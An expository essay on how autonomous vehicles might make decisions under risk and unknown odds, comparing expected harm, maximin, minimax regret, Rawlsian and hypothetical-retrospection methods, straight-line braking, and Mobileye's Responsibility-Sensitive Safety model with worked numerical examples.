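
Minimising expected harm treats a small chance of a large loss as equal to a larger chance of a smaller loss if the average loss is the same. Economists call this risk neutrality, and many people are not risk-neutral. They would rather have £100 for certain than a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether a machine that acts for people should share their caution.

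In Thoma's example, a vehicle approaches someone stumbling at the roadside while a car with two people in it comes up in the next lane. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. Changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the car. The vehicle's passenger is safe either way. Staying results in 0.003 expected deaths and changing lanes results in 0.002, so a risk-neutral vehicle changes lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay in lane, even after reflection, to rule out killing two people, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

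Over 100,000 such choices, always staying in lane leads to 300 expected deaths and always changing lanes to 200, so the caution that seemed reasonable for one driver results in about 100 more expected deaths. Thoma puts the chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 people at about 0.7%. If all the cases are independent, the chance that changing lanes turns out worse than staying is about one in 10,000.

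According to Thoma, a machine's attitude to risk should depend on whom it represents. If it represents the designers or regulators who control a whole fleet, it should be risk-neutral. If it represents an individual user, it should be able to adopt that user's attitude, perhaps through a setting. Where the designers don't know the user's attitude, one attractive principle is to use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

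The case for letting the individual user choose the attitude to risk seems weak in this example, because the user faces no danger. The people in danger might each prefer a different attitude, and none of them gets to choose the setting. A user has a better claim to decide when the risk falls mainly on the user, such as whether to take a faster but riskier road. Geisslinger's planner combines the two attitudes without settling the question, since its average-risk term is risk-neutral and its greatest-harm term is extremely cautious.

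### Errors that every planner inherits

All these planners need someone or something to supply their probabilities. In Evans and colleagues' 2020 simulation, the researchers chose them. Most manoeuvres had a fixed 0.8 probability of going as planned and otherwise went slightly off course, whatever other road users were doing. Geisslinger and colleagues used predictions, but included only uncertainty about where other people would go, not errors in detecting or locating them.

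Their predictions also place a single bell-shaped spread around one path. This suits a car that may drive slightly faster or slower than expected, but not the bus on the bridge, which will either keep drifting or steer back. A spread centred on one of these paths can give almost no probability to the other, and a spread wide enough to cover both also covers positions in between, where the bus is unlikely to be.

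Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same prediction network as Geisslinger's team. They found that it often gave physically impossible predictions, which were also overconfident, particularly about the first moments. When a predicted acceleration was too high, they replaced the forecast with one that assumed a constant speed and rate of turn.

Small errors in the estimates can reverse a decision. The average risk of path 1, past the pedestrian, was only 0.0005 lower than that of path 2. If the pedestrian's true risk on path 1 were 0.0111 instead of 0.010, path 2 would have the lower average risk. In Thoma's example, if the true chance of a crash when changing lanes were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the policy would kill about 400 people in 100,000 cases instead of 200, more than the 300 expected from staying in lane.

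A cap on acceptable risk does not protect against such errors, because the planner applies the cap to the same estimates. A planner using the predictions that Uber's software made in Tempe would probably have calculated very little risk to the woman until the last 1.5 seconds before the crash, whatever weights its designers had chosen.

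## What can an agent do when it cannot trust its probabilities?

A planner that minimises expected harm treats a guessed probability like a measured one, whereas decision theorists distinguish between them. The odds are known at a fair roulette table, but they may be unknown when a vehicle meets a bus, because nothing the vehicle can observe shows how likely the bus is to be full. In *Uncertainty and Control*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the traditional names for these situations, decisions "under risk" and "under uncertainty". Since engineers also use "risk" for expected harm, "known odds" and "unknown odds" are clearer.

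Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, counts idealised dice and coins as the only clear cases of known probabilities, and says that people who work with exact probabilities elsewhere have chosen to simplify the problem. The simplification does little damage when a developer has recorded thousands of left turns at the same junction, but it is much less safe for events that hardly anyone has recorded, such as a bus swerving on a bridge.

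### One person or forty

In Goodall's bridge example, suppose the vehicle knows that the bus driver will correct in time with probability 0.2. It also knows that the bus holds either 1 person or 40, but not how likely each is. On the same invented numbers as before, the expected deaths are:

| Trajectory | Bus holds 1 | Bus holds 40 | Worst case | Largest regret | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
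| A. Leave the bridge | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.9 |
| B. Hit the bus head-on | 0.32 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| C. Squeeze past on the right | 0.504 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0.54 | 0.972 |

Regret here means how many more expected deaths an option leads to than the best option for that bus. If the bus holds 1 person, for example, leaving the bridge leads to 0.9 expected deaths and hitting the bus leads to 0.32, so A's regret is 0.58.

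No sensible rule selects C, because B is better for either bus. Maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, selects A. Minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, selects B. A vehicle that treats the two buses as equally likely also selects B.

Maximin in effect assumes that the worst will happen, so its choice depends on which possibilities the designers include in the table. If the software allows for at most 29 people on a bus, B's worst case is 0.88 and the vehicle hits the bus. If it allows for 31, B's worst case is 0.92 and the vehicle drives off the bridge. Suppose also that a boat with fifty people aboard might be passing underneath, and that a falling car would kill each of them with probability 0.1. A's worst case rises to 5.9, so maximin selects B again, even if such a boat passes only once in ten years.

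An agent could ignore any sufficiently improbable possibility, but Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that its decisions would then depend on how somebody happens to describe the world. Suppose the software ignores chances below one in 10,000, and there is a one-in-5,000 chance that someone is standing under the bridge. The software takes this person into account. But if a programmer splits the possibility into four equally likely ones, according to where the person is standing, each has a one-in-20,000 chance and the software ignores them all. Barrington also points out that an agent who ignores small chances cannot tell a small one from a much smaller one.

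The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that expected value may give tiny probabilities implausible weight when the stakes are as high as human extinction. This matters less on a road, where a crash can kill only a limited number of people. A one-in-a-million chance of the boat would add 0.000005 to A's expected deaths.

Minimax regret takes both buses into account, but it too ignores how likely each one is. If buses on this route are full nineteen times out of twenty, B results in 1.06 expected deaths on average and A in only 0.9, yet the rule still selects B. Adding an option that the rule rejects can also change which of the others it selects. Suppose the vehicle could try a fourth manoeuvre, D, which would result in 1.2 expected deaths against a nearly empty bus and 0.3 against a full one. The largest regrets become 0.6 for A, 0.8 for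 B, 1.14 for C and 0.88 for D. The rule now selects A, so the vehicle leaves the bridge instead of hitting the bus, although the expected deaths for A and B are the same as before.

The result of assigning equal odds depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities, as in the example of the unseen book. If the designer splits "full" into 37, 38, 39 and 40 people, and gives each number the same probability as 1 person, the average is 31 people. The expected loss from B is then 0.92, and the vehicle chooses A.

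A better approach is to work out which values of the missing probability would change the choice. A beats B only if the chance of a full bus exceeds about 0.74, so the agent needs to know only whether the chance is above or below that figure. Passenger records would settle this in advance for most routes, and the answer would probably differ between a school bus at 8:30 in the morning and a city bus at midnight. The agent needs the rules for unknown odds only when the plausible estimates fall on both sides of 0.74.

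### Leben's case for the worst-off person

The philosopher Derek Leben defended maximin for vehicles in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). His argument comes from John Rawls, who asked what rules people would accept from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position in society they would have. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, since any of them might end up in it.

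Leben applies this to the people in a crash. The vehicle estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then chooses the action whose lowest survival probability is highest. If two actions tie, it compares their next-lowest probabilities, and if all the probabilities tie, it chooses at random.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through an example with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the vehicle brakes, it hits the pedestrians, who each survive with probability 0.05. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger survives with probability 0.01. Anyone the vehicle doesn't endanger survives with probability 0.99. The vehicle brakes because the worst-off person then has a 0.05 chance of survival rather than 0.01, even though braking leads to 3.81 expected deaths and swerving to 1.03. If the 0.05 and 0.01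 were swapped, it would swerve. The choice therefore depends on a difference of four percentage points, which no harm model is accurate enough to estimate reliably.

Someone behind the veil might not choose this rule. A person equally likely to be any of the five would have a 0.24 probability of surviving if the vehicle brakes and 0.79 if it swerves. The economist John Harsanyi argued that such reasoning leads from Rawls's starting point to utilitarianism.

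Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the dispute to the continuity axiom, which implies that a rational person can accept some gambles that include even the most terrible outcome, if its chance is small enough. The axiom looks sound on the road, because people accept a tiny chance of death whenever they drive to a shop. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* instead questions whether people behind the veil could have the information needed to assign equal odds for some of the principles they compare. This is less of a problem when a single crash involves five known people.

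Leben's rule also differs from the maximin in the bridge table, which judges each option by what happens if the bus is full. Leben's rule judges each option by the worst-off person's chance of survival. On the bridge, that person is always the passenger, who survives with probability 0.1 under A, 0.7 under B and 0.52 under C, so Leben's vehicle hits the bus. The rule doesn't require a count of the people aboard, which is an advantage when the vehicle cannot get one. But the vehicle would also hit a double-decker known to be carrying eighty people, causing 1.9 expected deaths instead of 0.9.

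### Defending the choice afterwards

Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, proposes a procedure instead of a formula. It judges each action from the end of each of its possible futures:

1. For each action, look for the futures in which it would be hardest to defend.
2. Imagine that one of them has happened and judge the decision from there, taking into account the events along the way as well as the result. Use only the information available at the time of the decision, and the values the agent holds now.
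3. Choose an action that is acceptable in every future. If there isn't one, choose the action whose least acceptable future is the least objectionable.

Hansson gives the example of a factory owner who installs a fire alarm in a temporary building. If there is never a fire, the owner can defend the alarm because it might have saved lives. If there is a fire, the owner may wish for the sprinklers that seemed too expensive. The decision to install only the alarm may still have been right, because a fire was unlikely and sprinklers would have left less money for other investments.

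Hansson's procedure disregards the owner's wish for sprinklers because it is regret about how things turned out. Minimax regret, by contrast, counts 0.2 extra deaths against B if the bus turns out to be full, even if the vehicle had no way of knowing. Hansson would ask whether hitting the bus was a reasonable choice on the evidence. It probably was if the bus was a city bus at midnight. If it was a school bus on a weekday morning, the vehicle's designers would struggle to explain why they had ignored the time of day. Choosing C would be indefensible in either case, since B was better for both buses.

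Hansson argues that expected value becomes hard to defend once somebody has died. A company responsible for an accident rarely describes the deaths as part of a policy that maximised total benefit, and accident investigators ask how to prevent the next one. But companies' public statements are weak evidence about what is right. In hindsight, people also give more weight to victims they can name, such as the passenger who went off the bridge, than to the unknown people who lived because the same policy worked elsewhere. Hansson's second step is meant to correct for this, but it works only if people can set aside what they know about the outcome.

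He accepts some uses of expected values. If compulsory seat belts would cut a country's road deaths from 400 a year to 300, and the aim is to reduce deaths, he thinks the averages are a strong argument for requiring them. He resists using expected values for single or very rare events, where chance does not even out.

Hansson also thinks uncertainty gives people more freedom to choose. A doctor who has solid evidence that one drug cures 80% of patients and another 70% should prescribe the first, other things being equal. If the figures are unreliable, the doctor has more room to choose. This seems right for a doctor who cannot get better figures, but a manufacturer can collect more data, and it should not gain the freedom to favour its own passengers by declining to do so.

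### From a procedure to a program

Hansson's procedure relies on human judgement about what is defensible. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that replaces this judgement with two questions. A user supplies the available actions, each action's possible futures and their probabilities, the value of different outcomes, and any outcomes that a moral rule forbids.

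For each future, the program generates an argument that the action leading to it was acceptable. The argument fails if a different action led to a future that was better by some moral theory and was also the better bet beforehand by the same theory. An action's acceptability is the total probability of its futures whose arguments survive, and the program selects the most acceptable action.

The test case is a university library system that uses other students' borrowing records to identify which book would help a student who has left revision to the last night. Recommending the book raises the student's probability of passing from 0.3 to 0.54, but there is a 0.05 chance that the other students find out how the system used their data.

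| What counts | The program's choice |
|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, others finding out −1 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, others finding out −5 | Stay silent |
| Passing is worth 1, and a rule forbids misusing data | Stay silent |

In the third row, recommending has an expected value of 0.54 − 0.25, or 0.29, against 0.3 for staying silent. When the only theory is that better outcomes are better, the program always selects the action with the highest expected value, because an argument for an action can fail only against an action with a higher expected value. A vehicle whose only rule is "save the most lives" would therefore still choose the action with the lowest expected number of deaths.

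The method makes a difference only when theories conflict, as in the last row. Recommending the book breaks the rule on data in every future, so its acceptability is 0. Staying silent is indefensible only if the student fails, which happens with probability 0.7, so its acceptability is higher, at 0.3, and the system stays silent.

The program accepts numbers or words such as "probable", which means anything from 63% to 87%. Words make vague information easier to enter, but no more precise. If a full bus is "probable", the chance could be above or below 74%, the threshold for choosing between A and B.

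The program also departs from Hansson when no action is fully defensible. Suppose one action has a 1% chance of leading to a future that would be outrageous even allowing for how unlikely it was, and another has a 30% chance of leading to a mildly objectionable one. Hansson's third step selects the second action. The program selects the first, because it adds up the probabilities of failure without regard to how bad each failure is.

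### Should Hal steal the insulin?

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) extended the method from single actions to plans in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*. Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and whose neighbour Carla has some. In the simplest version, Hal's next delivery is two hours away. If he waits, he dies with probability 0.6 in each hour, so he survives with probability 0.16. If he steals Carla's insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. The expected number of deaths is 0.84 if he waits and 0.5 if he steals.

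Kolker and colleagues apply two theories of equal rank, one that counts deaths and one that forbids theft. They score each plan by its non-acceptability, the probability of ending in a future where the plan is indefensible. Waiting scores 0.84, because it is indefensible whenever Hal dies. Stealing scores 1.0, because every future then contains a theft. Waiting has the lower score, so under this method Hal should wait.

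The ban always prevails in this set-up because stealing always gets the maximum score of 1.0. Hal should therefore wait even if stealing were certain to save both people and waiting gave him a 1% chance. Two theories with the same rank can thus have very unequal influence. Ranking the number of deaths above the ban would reverse the result, but somebody has to decide on that ranking.

For larger problems, the planner works in two stages. It first searches forward from the start and discards any plan that another plan beats on one moral consideration and at least matches on the rest. It then traces every possible future of the remaining plans, compares their arguments, and selects the plan with the lowest non-acceptability. If plans also have practical costs, the planner can enforce a budget and break ties by choosing the cheapest plan.

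Kolker and colleagues tested it on a version in which the delivery is 200 minutes away and Hal can act every ten minutes. Without insulin, he has a 0.6 probability of dying at each step, so if he waits at home his chance of surviving is about one in 90 million. He may be caught on the way to Carla's house, and he can leave her money.

| Theories and their ranking | Selected plan | Non-acceptability |
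|---|---|---|
| Hal's life and Carla's life, equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's life first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's life first | Steal | 0 |
| Both lives and a ban on theft, equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's life and a ban on theft without compensation, both above Carla's life | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

The ban no longer wins, probably because Hal often dies or gets caught before he takes anything, so few futures contain a theft. Kolker and colleagues suggest that compensation makes the theft easier to defend, since the score falls from 0.237 to 0.147. But Carla's life also ranks lower in the last row. With that ranking and no rule about theft, the score was 0, so the compensation rule raised it by 0.147. Adding the outright ban to the equal ranking raised the score by only 0.128.

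Each run of the planner took between 52 and 77 milliseconds on a laptop, for a problem with only 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the computation to grow exponentially and recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. A designer could use it to examine a vehicle's policy offline, but the vehicle could hardly run it in traffic. The planner deals with disagreement between moral theories and with uncertainty about which outcome will occur, but it needs a probability for every step, so it doesn't address unknown odds.

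### Slowing down to find out

An agent that cannot tell which option is best can sometimes put off the choice until it knows more. If the bus on the bridge is equally likely to hold 1 person or 40, learning the number would cut expected deaths from 0.71 to 0.61, so finding out is worthwhile if the delay adds less than 0.1 expected deaths.

An approaching bus leaves little time to gather more information, but ordinary streets offer many easy ways to do so. A vehicle can creep forward at a junction until its cameras see past a parked van. It can slow down and watch whether a pedestrian starts to cross, or sound its horn to find out whether the pedestrian is paying attention.

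Slowing down gains time and makes any collision less severe, so it helps even if the vehicle learns nothing more. Uber's software in Tempe instead delayed braking in case of a false alarm, although a false alarm does little harm if the car brakes gently. The car was about 107 metres from the point of impact when it first detected the woman. Braking at only 2 metres per second squared, roughly what a driver does for a red light, would have stopped it in about 100 metres, before the software had settled whether she was a bicycle or a car.

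The same idea gives a speed limit for places where the vehicle cannot see far. Suppose a parked lorry hides everything more than 10 metres ahead, the vehicle takes 0.5 seconds to react, and it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. To stop within the distance it can see, its speed v in metres per second must satisfy

0.5v + v²/(2 × 6) ≤ 10

The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. The highest speed that satisfies this is about 8.4 m/s, or 30 km/h.

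| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching someone who appears 10 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10 m | Stops just in time |
| 40 km/h | 16 m | 30 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 45 km/h |

The vehicle does not need to know how likely it is that someone is behind the lorry, or how many people are there or how old they are. This is worst-case reasoning, like maximin, but here the vehicle can prevent the worst case instead of moving the danger onto someone else. Faster computers would help little, since even a vehicle that reacted instantly could go no faster than 39 km/h.

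The limit protects only people who come into view at least 10 metres away. The Waymo vehicle in Santa Monica was travelling below the limit, at 17 mph (7.6 m/s), but the SUV presumably hid the girl until she was less than 10 metres away. If people might step out 5 metres ahead, the limit falls to 19 km/h, and at 2 metres it falls to 10 km/h.

### What constant caution costs

Parked cars line many streets, so a vehicle that always allowed for a child 2 metres ahead would crawl through most of a city. This is a milder form of the freezing robot problem. Anyone who values time at all needs to weigh the lost time against the lives saved.

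Driving at 30 km/h instead of 50 adds 4.8 seconds to a 100-metre stretch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone steps out 10 metres ahead on one trip in a million along that stretch, and that the collision at the higher speed kills one in five of them. The lower speed then saves one life in five million trips. If each vehicle carries one passenger, the delays add up to about nine months, which is little compared with a life. If people stepped out a thousand times less often, saving one life would require about 760 years of delays.

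A vehicle can follow the speed limit without any probabilities, but its designers need some, even if very rough, to decide where the limit should apply. If people stepped out a tenth as often as the designers thought, the limit would cause less than eight years of delay for each life saved, and most people would still think it worthwhile.

Caution can also lead to more deaths if slow journeys make passengers go back to driving themselves, because they drive less safely than the software. Designers can reduce this risk by slowing the vehicle only where something blocks its view and pedestrians are likely.

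Someone has to bear whatever danger remains. Hansson holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a shared practice that also benefits them. Drivers accept danger from other drivers in return for being allowed to drive. A child walking to school benefits much less from fast traffic and is far more vulnerable in a crash, so by Hansson's test, driving at 50 km/h is harder to justify past the school than on a ring road.

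## When should a machine follow a fixed rule instead of calculating?

The speed limit for streets where a parked lorry blocks the view is a fixed rule that designers set in advance, so the vehicle can follow it without estimating how many people might get hurt. But it helps only if the vehicle has slowed down before anyone steps out. Once a collision is unavoidable, the usual proposal is another fixed rule, to brake as hard as possible in a straight line, whoever is in the way. In 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, said that the answer in such dilemmas was almost always to "slam on the brakes".

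### Why braking usually beats swerving

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, defends this rule with an argument about tyres. She imagines a well-maintained car that will hit one obstacle if it brakes in a straight line and a different one if it swerves. Neither obstacle is another vehicle.

A moving car is dangerous mainly because of its speed, so it should lose as much speed as possible before impact. Davnall cites Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander, who found that a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h is more than twice as likely to die as one hit at 40 km/h, and more than five times as likely as one hit at 30 km/h. Only the tyres can slow the car, and steering uses some of their limited grip, leaving less for braking. If the car needs more grip than the tyres have, they start to slide, and sliding tyres grip less than rolling ones.

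A swerving car therefore either hits something at a higher speed or risks a skid. A skidding car is harder for other people to avoid, and it may spin and crash sideways, which is worse for the people inside. According to figures Davnall quotes, a crash that changes the car's velocity by 30 mph kills 3% of drivers in a frontal impact and 25% in a side impact.

A rough calculation shows how much speed a swerve costs. Braking and steering forces act at right angles, so the limit on grip is approximately

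b² + s² ≤ g²

where b is the braking, s is the sideways acceleration and g is the most the tyres can provide, all in metres per second squared. If g is 8 and the car uses 4 for steering, it can still brake at 6.9. Davnall describes the two forces as simply adding up, which would leave only 4 for braking and so overstates the cost of moderate steering.

Suppose this car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead when the brakes take hold. In a straight line, the car hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. If it swerves, it has moved 1.8 metres sideways by the time it reaches the pedestrian, enough to miss one person. But it is then doing about 30 km/h, with twice the energy, towards whatever is beside the lane. (This ignores the time that steering takes to act, so a real swerve would do worse.)

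To justify the swerve, the vehicle would have to know that hitting whatever is beside the lane is much less bad. Davnall argues that it rarely can. Two people on the pavement may hide a third, and a single elderly person may be more fragile than several young adults. Children who have run into the road may jump back towards the pavement just as the vehicle swerves that way. A verge may conceal a ditch that would roll the car over.

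### Where straight-line braking goes wrong

Davnall's argument supports braking in a straight line in nearly every case of her dilemma, though she concludes that a car should always do so. Suppose, for illustration, that a swerving car would hit people at a higher speed, tripling each person's chance of dying. Braking is then better unless more than three times as many people are in front of the car as beside it. A car could probably recognise some of these exceptions, because it is unlikely to mistake ten people for one, though it may well confuse three with two. Pedestrians are also much easier to count than passengers on a bus.

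She also applies the rule to an empty car on a straight road with flat verges, when the only person in sight steps out in front of it. She would still have the car brake, because she would let it swerve only if the grip, the ground and the pedestrian's reaction were certain. That standard is too strict. Suppose braking would kill the pedestrian with probability 0.3, and swerving would do so only in a skid, with probability 0.05. The car should then swerve, even though the outcome is uncertain.

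Higher speeds also weaken the case for braking alone. Goodall notes that on a highway it is often more effective to brake and swerve, or even to swerve and accelerate. At 108 km/h, the car in the example needs 56 metres to stop, but it can move two metres sideways within about 30 metres of travel. It would hit an obstacle 40 metres ahead at 58 km/h if it only braked, but could avoid it by swerving. A vehicle therefore has to check for an escape route before it treats a crash as unavoidable. This is consistent with Davnall, whose dilemma assumes that the swerve also ends in a collision.

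Goodall proposed that developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists agree on a few rules, such as preferring property damage to injury and injury to death. He expected any such list to be incomplete, because vehicles will keep meeting freak accidents and new road designs. Where the rules conflict or do not cover the situation, his fallback is for the vehicle to "brake and evade". He doesn't explain how sharply it may steer or towards what, which Davnall tries to settle.

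Other vehicles complicate the decision further. In Davnall's example, a tarpaulin blows onto the road while a lorry follows too closely. The car would do best to brake gently and run over the tarpaulin, but it would need to recognise that the object is harmless. She admits that such cases have no easy answer, and defends hard braking in them only as a cautious policy.

Braking would help a great deal on the bridge, although she also doubts that it does much against an oncoming lorry. In the earlier example, a 1,500 kg car at 15 m/s met a 12,000 kg bus at 10 m/s, and the car's velocity changed by 22 m/s. If the car has stopped before the bus hits it, the change is 8.9 m/s, not far above the level at which about 10% of people are seriously injured. Braking at 7 m/s², the car can stop in time if the bus is at least 38 metres away when the brakes take hold. Braking also gives the bus driver longer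 to correct, and the car can do it without knowing how many people are on the bus.

### How far behind should a car stay?

A vehicle can avoid many of these emergencies by keeping its distance, but the right distance seems to depend on what the driver ahead will do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, replaced guesses about intent with stated limits on how badly other people can reasonably be expected to behave. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

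"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" accepts that no car can rule out every crash, and that a driver who prepared for everything other people might do could never leave the car park. The law instead expects reasonable care, and the paper's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), puts one interpretation of that into numbers. A car should not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly. It should give way to a driver who fails to yield, even when it has right of way. It should also be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

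For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The response time of the car behind is ρ, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. After that, it brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking it has to expect from the car in front.

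Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During the response time, the car behind covers 7.5 metres at its original speed and another 0.25 metres by accelerating. It is then travelling at 16 m/s and needs 256/8, or 32 metres, to stop. The car in front stops in 225/16, or about 14.1 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 metres.

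The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7 m |
| The car behind takes 1 second to respond | 38.1 m |
| The car behind brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 15.0 m |
| The car in front may brake at 10 m/s² | 28.5 m |
| The car in front may stop instantly | 39.8 m |

When the gap becomes too small, the car behind must make what RSS calls the proper response. It may not accelerate at more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, as long as that car brakes no harder than *B* and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a later study, formally checked such proofs, including the case of two cars meeting head-on in one lane.

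The rule also takes little computation. The vehicle calculates the proper response to each neighbour separately, and each response limits how much the vehicle may accelerate. It then obeys the strictest limit, so ten neighbours take only ten times as much work as one, whereas the number of joint futures a planner might consider multiplies with each new road user. Obeying the strictest limit works because RSS never requires a car to speed up for someone approaching from behind, which could conflict with braking for the car in front. As a result, the following-distance rule gives no protection against a tailgater.

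A proof also appeals to manufacturers because showing that a vehicle is safe through road testing takes so much driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted fewer than one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. To demonstrate that on the road, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, some 150 times the 200 million that Waymo reported in 2026, and start again whenever it changed the planning software. But the proof covers only the vehicle's decisions. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a vehicle cannot guarantee a safe distance from a car it fails to detect. RSS would not have saved the woman in Tempe as long as Uber's software predicted that she would stand still outside the car's lane.

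### When somebody breaks the assumptions

The proof no longer holds if the car in front brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8. If the gap is exactly 25.7 metres and the car behind responds as badly as RSS allows, by accelerating for half a second and then braking at only 4 metres per second squared, it hits the car in front at about 17 km/h.

A real vehicle would probably respond better than that. If it did not accelerate and then braked at 7, it would stop with two metres to spare even if the car in front had stopped instantly. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the distances as intentionally conservative, and this margin is why a modest violation need not cause a crash.

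The oncoming bus breaks the assumptions more seriously. For two vehicles meeting in one lane, RSS assumes that both will brake, and allows the one in its proper lane to brake more gently. With the car at 15 m/s and the bus at 10 m/s, the same response time and acceleration as before, and braking of 3 m/s² for the car and 4 m/s² for the bus, the safe distance is about 71 metres. If the bus driver has fainted, the bus does not brake. RSS then assigns responsibility for the crash to the bus, but this does not protect the car's passenger. The rule about avoiding a crash without causing another would permit a move into an empty lane, but RSS has no rule for choosing between two crashes.

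Assigning responsibility in this way can also go wrong. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) considers a vehicle that benefits other road users by departing from the proper response. For example, a driver who sees a lorry approaching too fast from behind might release the brake and roll forward. This breaks the rule by leaving too small a gap in front, but the outcome is better because it saves everyone from a worse crash.

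Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose the values. If B is very large, the vehicle leaves so much space that traffic cannot flow normally, and if B is too small, the guarantee will often fail. According to *VLM-CASE* (2026), which cites studies of ordinary driving, no single set of values suits every road and all weather. Values that match average human behaviour may be too risky in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones.

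The engineering association IEEE published a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. It lists the kinds of behaviour by other road users that a safety model must at least take into account. These are limited to what experience makes reasonably foreseeable. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) contrasts this approach with requiring a vehicle to allow for people jumping sideways into the road at any moment. A companion document, which IEEE (2024) calls a recommended practice, covers how to choose the numbers and update them as a situation develops. IEEE has since approved an amendment to the standard.

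These documents show a designer's assumptions so that a regulator can dispute them, but the assumptions may still be wrong. A "reasonably foreseeable" limit is still a judgement about which dangers to ignore. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that RSS no longer has to predict what a particular driver wants. RSS therefore depends mostly on that judgement about which dangers to ignore.

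### A test that ignores the odds

John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim developed a moral test that needs no probabilities. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) applies it to a driver who has another car close behind when a pedestrian dashes into the road.

The test concerns action plans. A plan consists of an action and the reasons for it, such as "if I want to catch a bus, the stop is across the road and no cars are coming, I will cross". Agent a may not adopt a plan that conflicts with someone else's ethical plan without that person's informed consent. Two plans are compatible if

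◇ₐP(A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬□ₐP(C₁ ∧ C₂)

A₁ and A₂ are the actions, C₁ and C₂ are the reasons for them, and P means "it is physically possible that". ◇ₐ means that the agent a can rationally believe what follows, and □ₐ means that rationality requires a to believe it. The agent must be able to believe either that both actions could happen together or that the two sets of reasons could never apply at once. So a bystander may pull someone out of the path of a car they haven't seen. The person planned to cross only if no cars were coming, so the bystander does not interfere with that plan.

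In the driver's case, braking passes the test because the driver can rationally believe that the car behind might stop in time, even if that is unlikely. Driving on fails because it is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, which is incompatible with whatever the pedestrian planned to do next. The driver must therefore brake, and can work this out without counting anyone or estimating any harm.

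The test needs so little information because it treats a tiny chance of avoiding harm like a large one. Suppose braking would kill a motorcyclist close behind with probability 0.95, while carrying on would certainly break the pedestrian's leg but do nothing worse. Braking still passes and carrying on still fails, so the test requires the driver to brake, which few people would accept.

On the bridge, the test rules out none of the three options, because everyone might survive any of them. Kim and colleagues then apply a further principle, which is to choose the permitted action that the agent can rationally believe has the greatest expected benefit. So the vehicle must again estimate how many people are on the bus. Their account does help with the man who tries to ram an automated vehicle, because interfering with an unethical plan does not count as a violation.

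### What do official rules require?

In 2017, an ethics commission on automated driving appointed by Germany's transport ministry published twenty guidelines. The commission put human life above animals and property. It said that a genuine choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation for anyone to standardise or program it in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. It forbade both distinguishing between people by personal characteristics and offsetting victims against one another. But it said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, provided that the people who create the risk do not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

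Those statements seem to conflict, since a program that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes injure one person instead of several. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish a general policy from a decision about known victims. Francis and Karhu use the same distinction to defend the medical robot, whose program lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will die. Davnall's rule avoids the conflict because a vehicle that always brakes in a straight line never compares victims. In 2021 Germany wrote part of the guidance into its Road Traffic Act, which prohibits an automated vehicle's software from weighing lives by personal characteristics when the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one life or another.

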